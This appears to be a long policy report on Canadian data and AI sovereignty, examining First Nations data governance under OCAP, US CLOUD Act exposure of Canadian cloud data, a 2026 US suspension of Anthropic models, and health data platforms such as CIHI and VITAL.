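|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud company, servers in Canada | Yes | Yes | Normally no | Yes, under the contract |
| Canadian-owned supplier | Normally no | Yes | Normally no | Yes, under the contract |
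| Federal department | Normally no | Yes | Yes | Only if the department agrees or the law changes |
| The Nation, on its own server in Canada | Normally no | Yes | No, except for copies it gives to Ottawa | It already has them |

Moving from an American company to a Canadian one changes only the data's exposure to US orders. That is a gain, but many First Nations have had trouble with Canadian institutions more often than with American ones. Canadian control might have kept the Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples from going to Utah and Oxford, but Richard Ward could have misused them just as easily in Vancouver. The donors needed a rule against using their blood for a new purpose without asking them.

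A Nation in a legal dispute with Ottawa, such as a land claim, has a further reason for caution. An American cloud would not protect its files from Canadian courts, but the Nation also has little reason to feel safer with the new supplier just because Ottawa calls it sovereign. It would want to hold its own encryption keys in either case.

The two kinds of control conflict directly when Ottawa offers a smaller subsidy for the supplier a Nation prefers. Suppose a First Nation's software company needs $400,000 of computing for a health app. It prefers an American cloud because its staff know the system and the Nation already keeps the keys there. At the new rates, the fund would pay up to $200,000, leaving the company to pay the other $200,000. With a sovereign supplier at the same price, the company would pay $80,000. The company can still choose the American cloud, but it would pay $120,000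 more because Ottawa's definition of sovereignty differs from the Nation's.

National ownership also has little effect on how a model treats people. CSPC's *A Canadian Cloud Is Not Enough* argues that Canada should ask whose experiences teach AI systems "what is normal", and who can challenge the systems when they get the context wrong. In the Winnipeg hospital, a model might learn from past visits that patients from remote reserves rarely come back within a week, and so rate them as safe to send home. But some may have stayed away because the return flight was expensive. The model would make the same mistake on a Canadian or an American server, and a First Nation with access to the data would be more likely to catch it.

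So national control can help First Nations, but it does little unless they also have rights over the data. The government could add a fifth condition to its definition, requiring a sovereign supplier that holds First Nations data to accept the Nation's terms on who may use it and when to return it. ICES already works under similar terms in Ontario, so the idea is practical. It would be hard to know when the condition applied, because a cloud supplier usually can't tell which of a hospital's files describe First Nations patients, and the hospital may not know either. Even the Nations in Tui'kn needed the federal register to find their own members in Nova Scotia's data.

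## Whether foreign governments can reach or cut off Canadian cloud services

A foreign government can order a cloud company to hand over a customer's data or to stop serving the customer. The customer may never find out about a disclosure, since the service keeps running, but would notice a cutoff within minutes. In Canada the worry is mostly about the United States, because American firms run most of the cloud services Canadians rent.

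### What the CLOUD Act requires

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 added a short section to the U.S. Code, *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records*. The section, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires a provider to disclose data in its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. A court therefore considers whether the company can get at the data, and storing it in Ontario does not exempt it from disclosure. The section applies to communication services and to "remote computing services", which store or process data for customers and include much of the cloud business.

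Investigators still need legal authority for each demand. The rules are in an older section, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, and they depend on what the investigators want from the cloud company:

| What investigators want | What they need | Must they tell the customer? |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of stored files | A warrant from a judge | No |
| Contents of stored files, without a warrant | A subpoena or a court order | Yes, beforehand, unless the law allows a delay |
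| Name, login times, network address, payment details | A subpoena | No |
| Other records about the customer, but no contents | A court order based on specific facts | No |

The Balsillie Papers (2026) warn that US authorities can already demand Canadian data from any provider under US jurisdiction, without Canadian judicial review or notice to the Canadians affected. This is correct, but an American judge must first approve a warrant. These rules also cover only criminal investigations, so a US trade official could not use them to search Canadian tax files. American intelligence agencies have separate powers under other laws.

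### A request, step by step

Suppose prosecutors in Florida are investigating a prescription fraud ring and suspect a patient of the Toronto clinic, which keeps its records in an Ontario data centre run by an American cloud company.

The prosecutors can begin by asking the company to preserve the records, which doesn't require a judge's approval. The company must then keep them for 90 days, and for another 90 if the prosecutors ask again.

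Next they get a warrant and serve it on the cloud company, and the clinic receives nothing. According to an opinion article in BetaKit, the operator has both the legal duty and the technical ability to respond, even when the customer and the data are in Canada.

The company can contest the demand. It might argue that it does not control the records, for example, if an independent Canadian firm runs the servers and the American company cannot retrieve anything from them. If the prosecutors had used a court order instead of a warrant, the company could also object that the request was unusually large or burdensome.

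For Canada, the most important objection a provider could raise is that disclosure would break Canadian law. The CLOUD Act gives providers 14 days to raise such a conflict, but only if the other country has an agreement in force with the United States, and Canada has none. The provider would have to rely on comity, the practice by which judges give some weight to other countries' interests. The Act leaves that practice intact, according to a note printed just before the U.S. Code's *Backup preservation*, but a judge could consider Canada's interests and still order disclosure. A Canadian blocking statute, which ITIF recommends, would strengthen the provider's argument in a U.S. court but could also expose it to penalties in one country or the other.

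US law protects the company from being sued for complying with the warrant. The prosecutors don't have to tell the clinic about it. The company may tell the clinic unless a court has forbidden it, so a contract that promises notice is worth having but can't guarantee that the clinic will be told.

### The agreement Canada does not have

The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements that let each country's investigators request data directly from providers in the other. Canada and the United States began formal talks in 2022. They had not reached an agreement by August 2026, according to *Chasing Surveillance Powers, Canada Risks the CLOUD Act Deal It Needs* (Salgado, 2026).

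Canadian police want an agreement with the United States that would let them order data directly from American companies, which hold much of their evidence. They now have to request it through a treaty process that takes roughly three to six months, and Canada's intelligence service can't use that process. Britain has had such an agreement in force since October 2022. By October 2024, British authorities had sent 20,142 orders to American providers, or about 27 a day. American investigators had used the agreement far less to get data from British companies.

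The University of Toronto's Citizen Lab thinks Canada should refuse a cross-border surveillance agreement with the United States. In *Canada-U.S. Cross-Border Surveillance Negotiations Raise Constitutional and Human Rights Whirlwind* (2025), it objects that the United States does not recognise human rights obligations beyond its borders. Balsillie Papers' *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?* describes the agreement as trading away the principle that a Canadian institution must authorise foreign surveillance of Canadians for "marginal operational gains". Salgado emphasises the limits on such agreements. Requests must concern serious crimes and identify specific accounts, and neither country may use them to target the other's people or anyone located there.

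An agreement would have opposite effects on American and Canadian providers. An American company with Canadian customers could use the 14-day procedure to challenge a US demand, provided that Canadian law gave providers similar rights. It could also tell a designated Canadian authority about a demand even when a US court had forbidden it to tell the customer, so Ottawa could learn of some demands it can't see today. But the *CLOUD Act* (2018) lets a judge block disclosure only after finding that it would break the other country's law, that the customer is neither an American nor a US resident, and that the interests of justice favour blocking it.

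American investigators could send requests directly to a Canadian-owned provider, and Canadian law would no longer prevent it from answering. If the ban on targeting Canadians works, this would matter most to Canadian providers with customers in other countries and least to one that serves only Ontario hospitals.

Bill C-22, the federal bill on police access to data, complicates the talks. Policy Options (2026) reports Citizen Lab's view that the bill may be preparing the way for an agreement. Salgado thinks it could prevent one because it would let Canada order American companies to build surveillance capabilities into their products, which members of the US Congress protested in May. Both could be right if Ottawa wants an agreement but has written a bill that makes Washington less willing to sign one.

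*Doubling Down on Metadata* (Geist, 2026) reports that a Senate committee sent the bill back to the full Senate on 25 November with 11 amendments. The senators added a requirement that the powers be "necessary and proportionate". They rejected a proposal to limit compulsory retention to metadata (records of who connected, when and from where) that providers already collect. An American company that has to keep more metadata about Canadians for the Canadian police would also have more to give US investigators, who can get such records without telling the customer.

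### What a customer-held key protects

Cloud companies routinely encrypt the files they store, but they often hold the keys, which lets them decrypt a file to comply with a warrant. If the Toronto clinic alone held the key, the Florida prosecutors would have to ask Canadian authorities for help instead.

For this to work, the key has to stay outside the provider's systems, for example on a device in the clinic's building. Some cloud services let customers create and delete a key that remains in the provider's key store, where the provider's software does the decrypting. That helps if someone steals a disk, but it is weaker protection against an order to the provider. Even with a key kept at the clinic, the provider knows who logged in, when, and how much data they stored.

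The key protects less if the clinic wants a model to summarise a patient's chart, because the model needs readable text. The company may also keep a copy of that text after the model has finished, and the key protects only the original file. Anthropic kept customer data from Fable 5, its most powerful public model at the time, for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the model's safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An American company would therefore have held a chart sent to that model for a month, and a preservation request could have extended that by up to six months.

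If the provider uses chips with a sealed processing area, the clinic can check a signed report of the software running inside before releasing its key. The clinic still needs a provider that keeps no record of the text. It could avoid using an outside provider by running a model on its own computer. This is practical for a small model that summarises charts, but much harder for the most capable models.

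The House of Commons added language to Bill C-22 against orders that require decryption and against creating a "systemic vulnerability", and the Senate committee tightened the definition of that term. But as Geist notes, the definition still leaves out risks that relate only to people subject to a warrant. Salgado argues that a provider may be unable to open one person's data without weakening security for everyone on the service.

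### The models that disappeared in June

In the strategy, the Government of Canada warned against depending on platforms that a foreign government can restrict or withdraw. Eight days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

According to *Anthropic's AI shutdown and the risk to Canada's data centres*, the company could not separate Canadian and European users from American ones quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

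The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same day. Even with a good contract and a sympathetic supplier, a Canadian customer would have lost the models as quickly as anyone else.

Canadians were without Fable 5 for about 19 days. The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that the government had allowed a limited return of Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

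The practical harm in Canada was probably small. Fable 5 had been out for three days, too short for many organisations to build services around it, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. Losing a model that hospitals had used every day for a year would have been much worse.

The federal government had a more direct interest in Mythos. On 2 June AI minister Evan Solomon told reporters that Canada had access to it through its cyber security centre, according to Global News. The centre was to use it to find weaknesses in Canadian systems. BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model* identified the version as Claude Mythos Preview, whereas the order named Mythos 5, so the centre may have kept its access, though this is unclear. If the order had also covered the Preview version, the centre would have lost access ten days after Solomon announced it.

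Prime Minister Mark Carney responded on 14 June, during a visit to Ireland. He said that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" but that Canada would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis* reported that Carney, a former central banker, likened dependence on a few models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 crisis.

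Vass Bednar of the Canadian Shield Institute was more pessimistic, telling The Peak that access to AI could become "another bargaining chip for the Trump administration". The June order fits Carney's reading better, because it cut off Americans as well as foreigners and Anthropic's account of it mentions no dispute with Canada. But Bednar was talking about how access might be used in future, and relations have worsened since. When trade talks collapsed in the summer, Carney said that until the last minute the Americans had pressed demands touching on Canada's sovereignty, the French language and culture, according to *Canada's Data Isn't Sovereign If Trump Can Demand It* (Hislop, 2026).

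### Would Canadian data centres have helped?

Data centres in Canada would not have kept Fable 5 running. According to LBC, Amazon's cloud division said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions", so customers who used the models through Amazon's servers in Canada would also have lost access. Even if Anthropic had installed a copy in a Canadian-owned data centre, the order would have barred Canadians from using it.

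How much a Canadian data centre helps depends on what the US government withdraws. When it withdraws a single model, customers need another model that can do the same work, and they can use it on any cloud. In June, many customers could have switched to another Anthropic model the same evening if they had tested it beforehand.

If the U.S. government ordered American companies to cut off Canadian access to every AI model they host, Canadian customers would need to run their own copy of a model or use a service from a company such as Cohere. They could still run their copy on machines rented from Amazon or Microsoft, as long as the order didn't cover ordinary cloud services.

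Canadian-run data centres become essential only if the order covers cloud services as well as models. A hospital with a copy of a model would then need somewhere else to run it, and the order would also close other American clouds to it. Such an order would be far more drastic than the June one. It would interrupt email, payroll and patient records along with AI, and American companies would lose a large market. It is much less likely than another withdrawn model, but the damage would be great enough to justify some preparation.

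The government's planned 850 MW of capacity protects best against this unlikely case. Keeping copies of models and practising switching between them would protect better against the likelier case, and would need only a small part of that capacity. Carney's advice to diversify applies to both cases, though he did not say how much of each protection Canada needs.

### The federal sovereign cloud

In the strategy, the government promises a sovereign cloud for its own operations but sets no requirements for it and names no suppliers, so a department couldn't tell from the strategy what to buy or when. Elsewhere in the document, the government calls Canada's sovereign computing capacity "nascent, particularly in cloud", and lists ThinkOn among the Canadian firms that build data centres and cloud services.

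Hislop argued in September that Ottawa's latest guidelines still leave data in American-owned centres in Canada within reach of US law. To remove that exposure, the government would have to exclude suppliers under American control, or withhold encryption keys from them and forbid them to process readable data. The second option would rule out most uses of AI.

Canada's turn towards Europe may narrow the choice of suppliers in a different way. In *What If the U.S. Demanded This?*, Geist (2026) examines the cloud conditions behind Canada's digital pivot to the European Union by asking readers to imagine that Washington had demanded them. The imagined terms include equal access to government contracts, limits on a "Buy Canadian" approach to sovereign cloud, and a right for the other side to suspend the deal. If Ottawa accepted such terms from Europe, a European company could run part of the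 federal cloud. Canada would depend less on the United States, but the operator would be subject to another foreign legal system.

The government would also need to decide what must keep working if a foreign supplier withdraws. It could require a copy of every essential model on Canadian machines, software that runs without contacting a foreign server, and a yearly test with outside connections switched off. These conditions are easier to put in a first contract than to add after departments have moved their systems.

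### Four arrangements compared

The following table assumes that the provider can read the data and that Canada still has no CLOUD Act agreement. It covers stored data and ordinary cloud services. Under any of the four arrangements, Canadian users could lose access to a model that runs only on its American developer's systems.

| Arrangement | Can US investigators compel disclosure? | Can the US government stop the service? |
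|---|---|---|
| US provider, servers in the US | Yes | Yes, and the data is on American soil |
| US provider, servers in Canada | Yes, if the provider controls the data | Yes, though Canadian courts have authority over the building and machines |
| Canadian provider, US chips and software | Normally no, unless it has a significant US business | Not directly, but it can block new chips, updates and licences |
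| Government-run system, US chips and software | Normally only with Canada's cooperation | Not directly, but it can block the same supplies |

Changing the provider matters much more than moving an American provider's servers to Canada, which changes very little in either column. *Canada cannot rent its AI future forever* presents TELUS's data centre in Rimouski as a working Canadian example. It fits the third arrangement if it uses American chips, as nearly all AI data centres do. The BetaKit article warns that Canadian firms often take on American legal obligations when they expand into the United States, which can take them out of that arrangement. A department should therefore check a supplier's US business when it renews a contract as well as when it signs one.

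A government-run system is only slightly better protected from Washington than one run by a Canadian company. It has no American branch to serve with a warrant and no foreign buyer who might take it over. It depends just as much on American chips, but a ban on new chips would take effect slowly. A data centre that replaces a fifth of its GPUs each year would still have about four-fifths of its capacity after a year without deliveries, whereas a hosted model can become unavailable in an evening. Software could fail sooner than the chips. If a program has to renew its licence with an American server every 30 days, the whole data centre could stop within a month, even if every GPU still worked.

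## Health data as a national asset and as First Nations data

When the Government of Canada calls data a "strategic national asset", it mainly means data that governments already hold. Public institutions have collected this data over decades of delivering services, but the government says that companies and researchers who could turn it into products can't access it. It wants the data "mobilized to fuel innovation, productivity, and adoption across the economy". Health comes first because every Canadian relies on the public health care system, which produces clinical records on a scale that few countries can match.

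Two health projects get $100 million each. Either could use the hospital records of First Nations patients, which belong collectively to their Nations under OCAP.

### The Health Sector Data Space

The government is launching the Health Sector Data Space with the Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), a non-profit that compiles health data from across the country. The Data Space will link "secure, private and standardized datasets" for clinical trials, health research and measuring the health system's performance. The government describes the project in a single sentence of the strategy, and does not name the datasets, say whether companies may use them, or explain what patients will have agreed to.

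CIHI's existing rules are the best available guide. Companies can already apply for its data, according to CIHI's *Make a data request*, but they pay $360 an hour for staff time, twice the $180 that universities and Canadian hospitals pay. A request that took 40 hours to prepare would cost a software company $14,400, plus $2,650 a year for up to three people to use CIHI's secure computing environment. Those prices are unlikely to keep many companies out, but the laws and agreements under which CIHI got the data may prevent it from sharing some of it.

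Inside the secure environment, users can study individual patients' records, from which CIHI has removed identifying details. They can't access the internet from inside, log in from abroad or copy records out. Users may take out only aggregate results that pass CIHI's checks. A table of average waiting times is clearly aggregate, but a trained model is harder to classify because it is calculated from many records and may still reproduce parts of some of them. CIHI will need a clear rule on trained models if AI developers are to use the Data Space.

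Santis Health's *A response to Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) criticises the government for being "largely silent" on companies' access. Santis is a consultancy with clients who would benefit from that access, but it is right that the terms are unsettled. It lists "what data sovereignty rules will apply" among the open questions and urges readers to help write the rules over the coming year. First Nations would negotiate those rules at the same time as companies with paid advisers.

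Santis also wants Ottawa to use Bill S-5, a federal bill on connecting health records, to stop organisations from blocking the flow of data. Such a rule would need an exception for hospitals that withhold records because a First Nation has refused a particular use.

### How VITAL works

VITAL is a hospital data platform that physicians Fahad Razak and Amol Verma founded at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto. It is designed to make scans, prescriptions, vital signs and other clinical data available to researchers almost as soon as hospitals record them. Its first phase connects 160 hospitals in Ontario, Alberta and Quebec that serve over 20 million people. The 2024 compute programme provided up to $30 million of its early funding, according to a June release from the Government of Canada (2026).

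The new $100 million is for adding five provinces. Unity Health Toronto's *$100-million awarded to health data platform founded by St. Michael’s Hospital physicians* (2026) lists six provinces and the Northwest Territories as ready to join. Saskatchewan, where about one in ten people are First Nations, is not on the list.

Each province keeps its own records, and VITAL lets researchers analyse them together without moving them. This method is called federated learning. In its usual version, a team building a model to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, sends a copy of the model to each province. Each copy learns from the local records and returns its adjusted weights, which the team averages, giving more influence to provinces with more records. If one weight comes back as 0.2 from Ontario (50,000 records), 0.5 from Alberta (30,000) and 0.3 from Quebec (20,000), the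 new value is 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.06, or 0.31. The team then sends out the averaged model and repeats the cycle many times.

This protects the records in transit but not necessarily the privacy of the people in them. Regier (2026), in *Health data is the cornerstone of the government’s new AI strategy*, points out that a model's weights can reveal information about its training data, and that attackers have sometimes reconstructed whole records. Removing names also protects people less as more data about them leaks elsewhere. A recent breach of Alberta's voter registry exposed the names, addresses and contact details of nearly three million people, which someone could try to match against supposedly anonymous health files. Regier wants independent attack tests before provinces join VITAL, and more tests as new attack methods appear.

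Those tests would catch a model that exposes a patient but might miss one that exposes a community, for example by assigning a higher risk of drug misuse to everyone from a particular reserve.

Companies will probably have some access to VITAL. Unity Health Toronto says the platform is setting up ethical oversight and privacy protections that allow "responsible partnerships with the private sector". The University of Toronto's *Vital near real-time health data for Trials, Artificial Intelligence* says access is for "authorized research and innovation", a phrase that doesn't specify who authorizes it. According to CBC News' *Canada's AI strategy aims to make health data more accessible* (2026), experts expected the safeguards to include removing identifying information, admitting only trusted researchers and using Canadian-owned platforms. A project could meet all of these conditions without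 anyone asking the patient or the patient's Nation for permission.

### Two owners for one record

In its release, the federal government promises that each province and territory will "maintain ownership and oversight of its hospital data". Under OCAP, a First Nation owns the information about its members. A province and a First Nation can therefore both claim to own the same patient's chart. Ottawa can't easily settle this, because provinces run most hospitals and hold most of the records, but it can attach conditions to the $100 million it is giving VITAL.

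CIHI has gone further than the federal government in recognising First Nations' claim. One of its stated principles is that Indigenous peoples' sovereign rights include "ownership and governance of their data, irrespective of where it is housed". CIHI's *Our approach* requires approval from the appropriate First Nations, Inuit or Métis authorities "before we release or disclose data that can identify Indigenous persons or communities". This amounts to a veto, since researchers can't have the data without that approval, but CIHI created it by policy and could presumably change it the same way.

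The veto applies when data leaves CIHI, after hospitals have collected it and CIHI has compiled it. It also requires that the data can identify someone as Indigenous or point to a community. A file of 100,000 sepsis patients with no field for Indigenous identity or home community might need no approval, even if 5,000 of the patients were First Nations.

It can also be hard to tell which authority is appropriate. For a patient from a Manitoba First Nation who lives in Toronto, it could be the Nation's council, a regional health organisation, or both. Asking several hundred First Nations separately about every national study would take years, so regional bodies will have to give many of these approvals. They will need a clear mandate from the Nations they represent.

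CIHI has agreements with several such bodies. According to CIHI's *Relationships*, its 2021 memorandum with the health commission for First Nations in Quebec and Labrador recognises OCAP, the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples and the Quebec First Nations' own protocols. Later memoranda cover 33 communities that the Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority serves in northwestern Ontario and 14 that Giiwednong Health Link serves. In both memoranda, CIHI promises to "respect and support First Nations governance capacities", a much looser commitment than its rule on approvals.

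VITAL's federal funder says the platform "incorporates Indigenous-led governance to respect data sovereignty and privacy of Indigenous data". The most concrete part is a separate platform that VITAL is developing with the Indigenous Primary Health Care Council and Seventh Generation Midwives Toronto. It will connect the records of Indigenous primary care organisations with VITAL's hospital data, and those organisations will govern it. Researchers at Well Living House, an Indigenous health research centre at St. Michael's under the Métis physician Janet Smylie, are helping to lead the work.

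This relationship predates the strategy. According to Unity Health Toronto's *Rooted in two decades of building trust* (2026), Smylie, Elder Maria Campbell and hospital executives held a pipe ceremony in 2007 to signal that St. Michael's would share resources for Indigenous health research.

Still, the primary care organisations are health care providers, not First Nations governments. They serve First Nations, Inuit and Métis patients from many communities, and an agreement with them does not let any one Nation's council decide what happens to its members' data. A First Nations patient who has never used one of their clinics may also have a hospital record that only VITAL's main system covers.

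### One record, from bedside to model

Suppose a woman from a First Nation in northern Ontario goes to hospital with a high fever. Staff take blood, record her temperature and start antibiotics. Ontario's health privacy law normally lets them assume she consents to them keeping the records they need to treat her. Her chart is First Nations data from the first entry under FNIGC's definition, but making a nurse wait for a council's approval would be dangerous. For this stage of care, the Nation would instead decide general matters in advance, such as how the hospital asks patients about their identity.

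The hospital then copies her record into a provincial research network. The copy is not used for her own care, so under OCAP her Nation would decide whether to allow it. Ontario's law lets a hospital disclose records for research without the patient's consent if an ethics board approves the plan and the researchers sign an agreement. The law does not require the Nation's approval.

Next, a university team proposes a sepsis study. The federal research agencies' ethics policy requires researchers doing Indigenous research to engage with communities, as the Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging (CLSA) notes in a statement on its data. Engagement can lead to an agreement, but it is weaker than a right to refuse. A study of sepsis in all patients might not count as Indigenous research.

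The following table shows what happens to the record next, up to the point where a company sells the model to hospitals. It covers the case where the Nation has no separate agreement with whoever holds the data.

| Step | What the First Nation would decide under OCAP | What the rules require now |
|---|---|---|
| Staff record her treatment | How the hospital asks about identity and uses the answer | Her consent, which staff can normally assume |
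| The hospital copies her record for research | Whether to allow this new use | Ethics approval and an agreement with the researchers |
| A team proposes a sepsis study | Whether its members' data is included, and on what terms | Community engagement, if the study counts as Indigenous research |
| The team gets the record without her name | Who may see it, and for how long | At CIHI, an Indigenous authority's approval if the data can identify Indigenous people or a community; at VITAL, "Indigenous-led governance" with no published approval step |
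| The team trains a model on it | Whether the data may train a model, and what happens if the Nation withdraws | No separate decision by the Nation |
| A company sells the model | What the community gets in return | A federal licence if the model counts as a medical device, but no decision by the Nation |

Ethics rules may bring her community into the process at the third step. An Indigenous authority can't refuse until the fourth step, and then can do so only under CIHI's own policy. If the file containing her record doesn't identify her as First Nations or point to her community, the record could go from the point of care to a commercial model without her Nation deciding anything.

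The charge that governance starts too late is correct here, but the important missing decision is the Nation's, when the hospital makes the research copy. A right to decide at that point would not delay anyone's treatment, and the Nation could use it before any model was trained on the record, while the copy could still be deleted. The Chiefs of Ontario's agreement with ICES shows that a data holder can accept First Nations' terms.

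Hospitals in VITAL's first three provinces are already being connected, so First Nations there would be negotiating over a system that others have largely designed. The five additional provinces could still agree on terms with First Nations before connecting their hospitals. Researchers can't currently count on consistent rules across provinces. HDRN Canada's *Data Access Process*, a guide to health data holders across the country, says only that "additional steps may be required" for Indigenous data.

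Rules for governing Indigenous data can come years after the data is collected. The Canadian Longitudinal Study on Aging, an earlier project, collected its first round of data between 2010 and 2015, and about 3.7% of its participants identified themselves as Indigenous. It has since had to review its policies on how researchers use and govern those identifiers.

### What First Nations lose when data is missing

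First Nations patients can also be harmed when nobody collects or connects data about their care. In 2020 Joyce Echaquan, an Atikamekw woman, recorded staff insulting her in a Quebec hospital before she died there. CIHI (2026) describes her death as preventable, the result of racist care and part of a pattern in Canada. Researchers need records from many hospitals, not just one patient's recording, to measure how often First Nations patients wait longer, leave without treatment or die of conditions that doctors could have caught.

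Linked data has already shown such a gap in British Columbia. In 2017 the First Nations Health Authority reported that First Nations people in the province were three times as likely as other residents to die of an overdose. Provincial death records alone could not have shown this reliably, because they did not consistently identify First Nations people.

National figures are much weaker. After federal and provincial leaders discussed a decade of health funding in 2023, CIHI (2023) published a snapshot of the areas they had promised to improve. It had no data specifically about First Nations, Inuit or Métis. Caroline Lidstone-Jones, who heads the Indigenous Primary Health Care Council, says that Indigenous peoples have "for too long" been left out of the information systems used for health planning and investment. She supports VITAL's Indigenous-governed platform for that reason.

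Missing data can also hide a model's poor performance for First Nations patients. Suppose they make up 3% of sepsis cases, and a model catches 70% of their cases but 90% of other patients' cases. Its overall rate would be 89.4%, so a hospital that checked only the total would see almost nothing wrong. To find the problem, the hospital would have to know which patients were First Nations.

The identity field that would reveal the problem also triggers CIHI's approval rule, so leaving it out removes both protections. Including it makes the file more useful to a First Nation but also easier to misuse. Health Canada, for example, misused drug claims data by passing it on with community identifiers. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Will your Indigenous government be able to identify its citizens* recommends recording identity, with culturally safe collection, access for Indigenous governments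 and protection against misuse by others.

Good models could save lives where they are used. At St. Michael's, a large Toronto hospital, an AI system called CHARTWatch monitors patients' vital signs and warns staff when someone is likely to deteriorate. The government cites a study that found 26% fewer unexpected deaths on one ward after the hospital started using it. A small northern hospital with fewer staff might respond to the warnings more slowly, and a developer would need data from northern hospitals to find out.

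That data may be slow to arrive. HealthCareCAN's *Building the digital infrastructure for Canada’s health and life sciences ambitions* (2026) describes hospitals with outdated servers, poor connections and record systems that can't exchange data, and finds the worst problems in rural, remote and northern areas. HealthCareCAN represents hospitals and is asking for a ten-year federal fund, so it has an interest in emphasizing these problems. VITAL has separate money for adding rural hospitals. But if the big urban hospitals connect first, developers will build their early models mostly without data from patients in remote First Nations, whatever those Nations decide about consent.

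### Where First Nations direct the analysis

The Sioux Lookout First Nations Health Authority is a clear recent example of a First Nations organisation using linked data for its own purposes. In August 2025, it released a report, produced with CIHI, on cancer in its communities from 2006 to 2022. A steering committee of First Nations community leaders guided the report's narrative from start to finish, according to ihtoday.ca's *A collaborative approach to cancer reporting*. The report led to a ten-year cancer strategy based on Indigenous knowledge and the communities' priorities.

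That account comes from CIHI, which has reason to present the partnership favourably, and it is too early to know whether the strategy will reduce deaths. But the project shows that a long, detailed study of sensitive data is possible under First Nations leadership. The leaders also had a say in which findings mattered and what to do about them, whereas a university team studying the same records could have left them out of those decisions.

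In British Columbia, the First Nations Health Authority, the provincial Ministry of Health and Indigenous Services Canada share responsibility for a data agreement, which none of them may change without the other two. They jointly published a progress report on it, *Tripartite Data Quality and Sharing Agreement* (2021). First Nations therefore share control with both governments but do not have the sole authority that OCAP describes. In Alberta, some First Nations have chosen to use a standard home care assessment with CIHI under OCAP, aiming to improve access to care.

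The cancer field has also tried putting governance first in a national plan. The Canadian Partnership Against Cancer's *Advancing First Nations, Inuit and Métis cancer data sovereignty* says that the pan-Canadian Cancer Data Strategy treats First Nations, Inuit and Métis data sovereignty as "a foundational element" of a modern, equitable health system. The federal government could have used similar language for its health data projects without giving up its economic aims.

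Under VITAL's design, researchers send their models to the data, so a regional First Nations centre could in principle join the network as a separate data holder, alongside the provinces. The centre would keep its members' research records on its own machines, approve each model before it arrived and inspect anything sent out. If a Nation withdrew, the centre could leave that Nation's records out of later training, but could not remove them from models already trained.

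Someone would have to identify the centre's members accurately, and hospitals would have to send those members' records to the centre instead of adding them to the provincial copy. The centre would also need permanent staff and secure equipment. Federal funding for planning the First Nations regional centres ran out in March 2025, about 15 months before Ottawa announced its $100 million for VITAL.

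## Data centres on First Nations territory

Data centres need land, water and a lot of electricity, and across much of Canada First Nations have treaty rights to use the land and rivers involved. A Nation can therefore have a stake in a data centre that holds none of its data. Maleki argues that building sovereign compute on contested water does not achieve sovereignty.

Investors want to build far more data centre capacity than the federal government plans to support. The 850 MW of sovereign capacity projected for 2030 is about 4% of the 20 GW of proposals that Wilson and Chernomas cite. In *Statement from Stephen Legault*, the campaign group Environmental Defence says 30 data centres proposed in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand. Most disputes over land and water will therefore probably involve projects outside the federal programme.

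### Consultation and consent

The Crown, meaning the federal and provincial governments, has a constitutional duty to consult. The duty arises when a government knows of an Aboriginal or treaty right, or a credible claim to one, and is considering a decision that might harm it. The stronger the right and the more serious the possible harm, the more the government has to do. For a minor decision, it may only have to notify the First Nation and discuss its concerns, but for a major one it may have to change the project. The Nation must also state its concerns and consult in good faith, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Cowichan Tribes v Canada (AG), 2020 BCSC 1507*.

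Free, prior and informed consent is a higher standard set by the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. Under the Declaration, governments must consult a people to obtain its consent before approving a project that affects its lands or water. The people must be able to decide without pressure and with full information. Lawyers disagree about whether this amounts to a veto, because the Declaration does not specify what happens if a people refuses.

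If a province is considering a licence to take water from a river where a First Nation fishes, its duty to consult might require it to share its flow data, listen to the Nation and ban pumping when the river is low. It could then issue the licence even if the Nation still objected. If the licence required consent, the province would have to offer terms the Nation accepted or refuse the licence. Canada's 2021 United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Act covers federal laws, but provinces issue most water licences under their own laws.

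### Wonder Valley

Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor and television personality, wants to build a data-centre campus called Wonder Valley about 40 kilometres south of Grande Prairie, in northwestern Alberta. *Kevin O’Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026) gives a cost of $70 billion and a capacity of 7.5 GW, while *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) gives a capacity of 9 GW. Even 7.5 GW is about seven times the capacity of the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, and more than the government thinks all commercial AI users in Canada will need by 2030. At 7.5 GW, the cost is about $9 million per megawatt, compared with roughly $42 million for Bell's buildout, so the $70 billion probably excludes most of the chips.

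The site is in a 7,000-acre industrial zone on provincial land. Alberta transferred land there to the Municipal District of Greenview in 2024. In March 2025, O'Leary's company, O'Leary Digital, signed an agreement with Greenview to acquire some of the land and the water licence, according to Fasken's *Dispute Over AI Data Centre Water Rights Continues* (2026).

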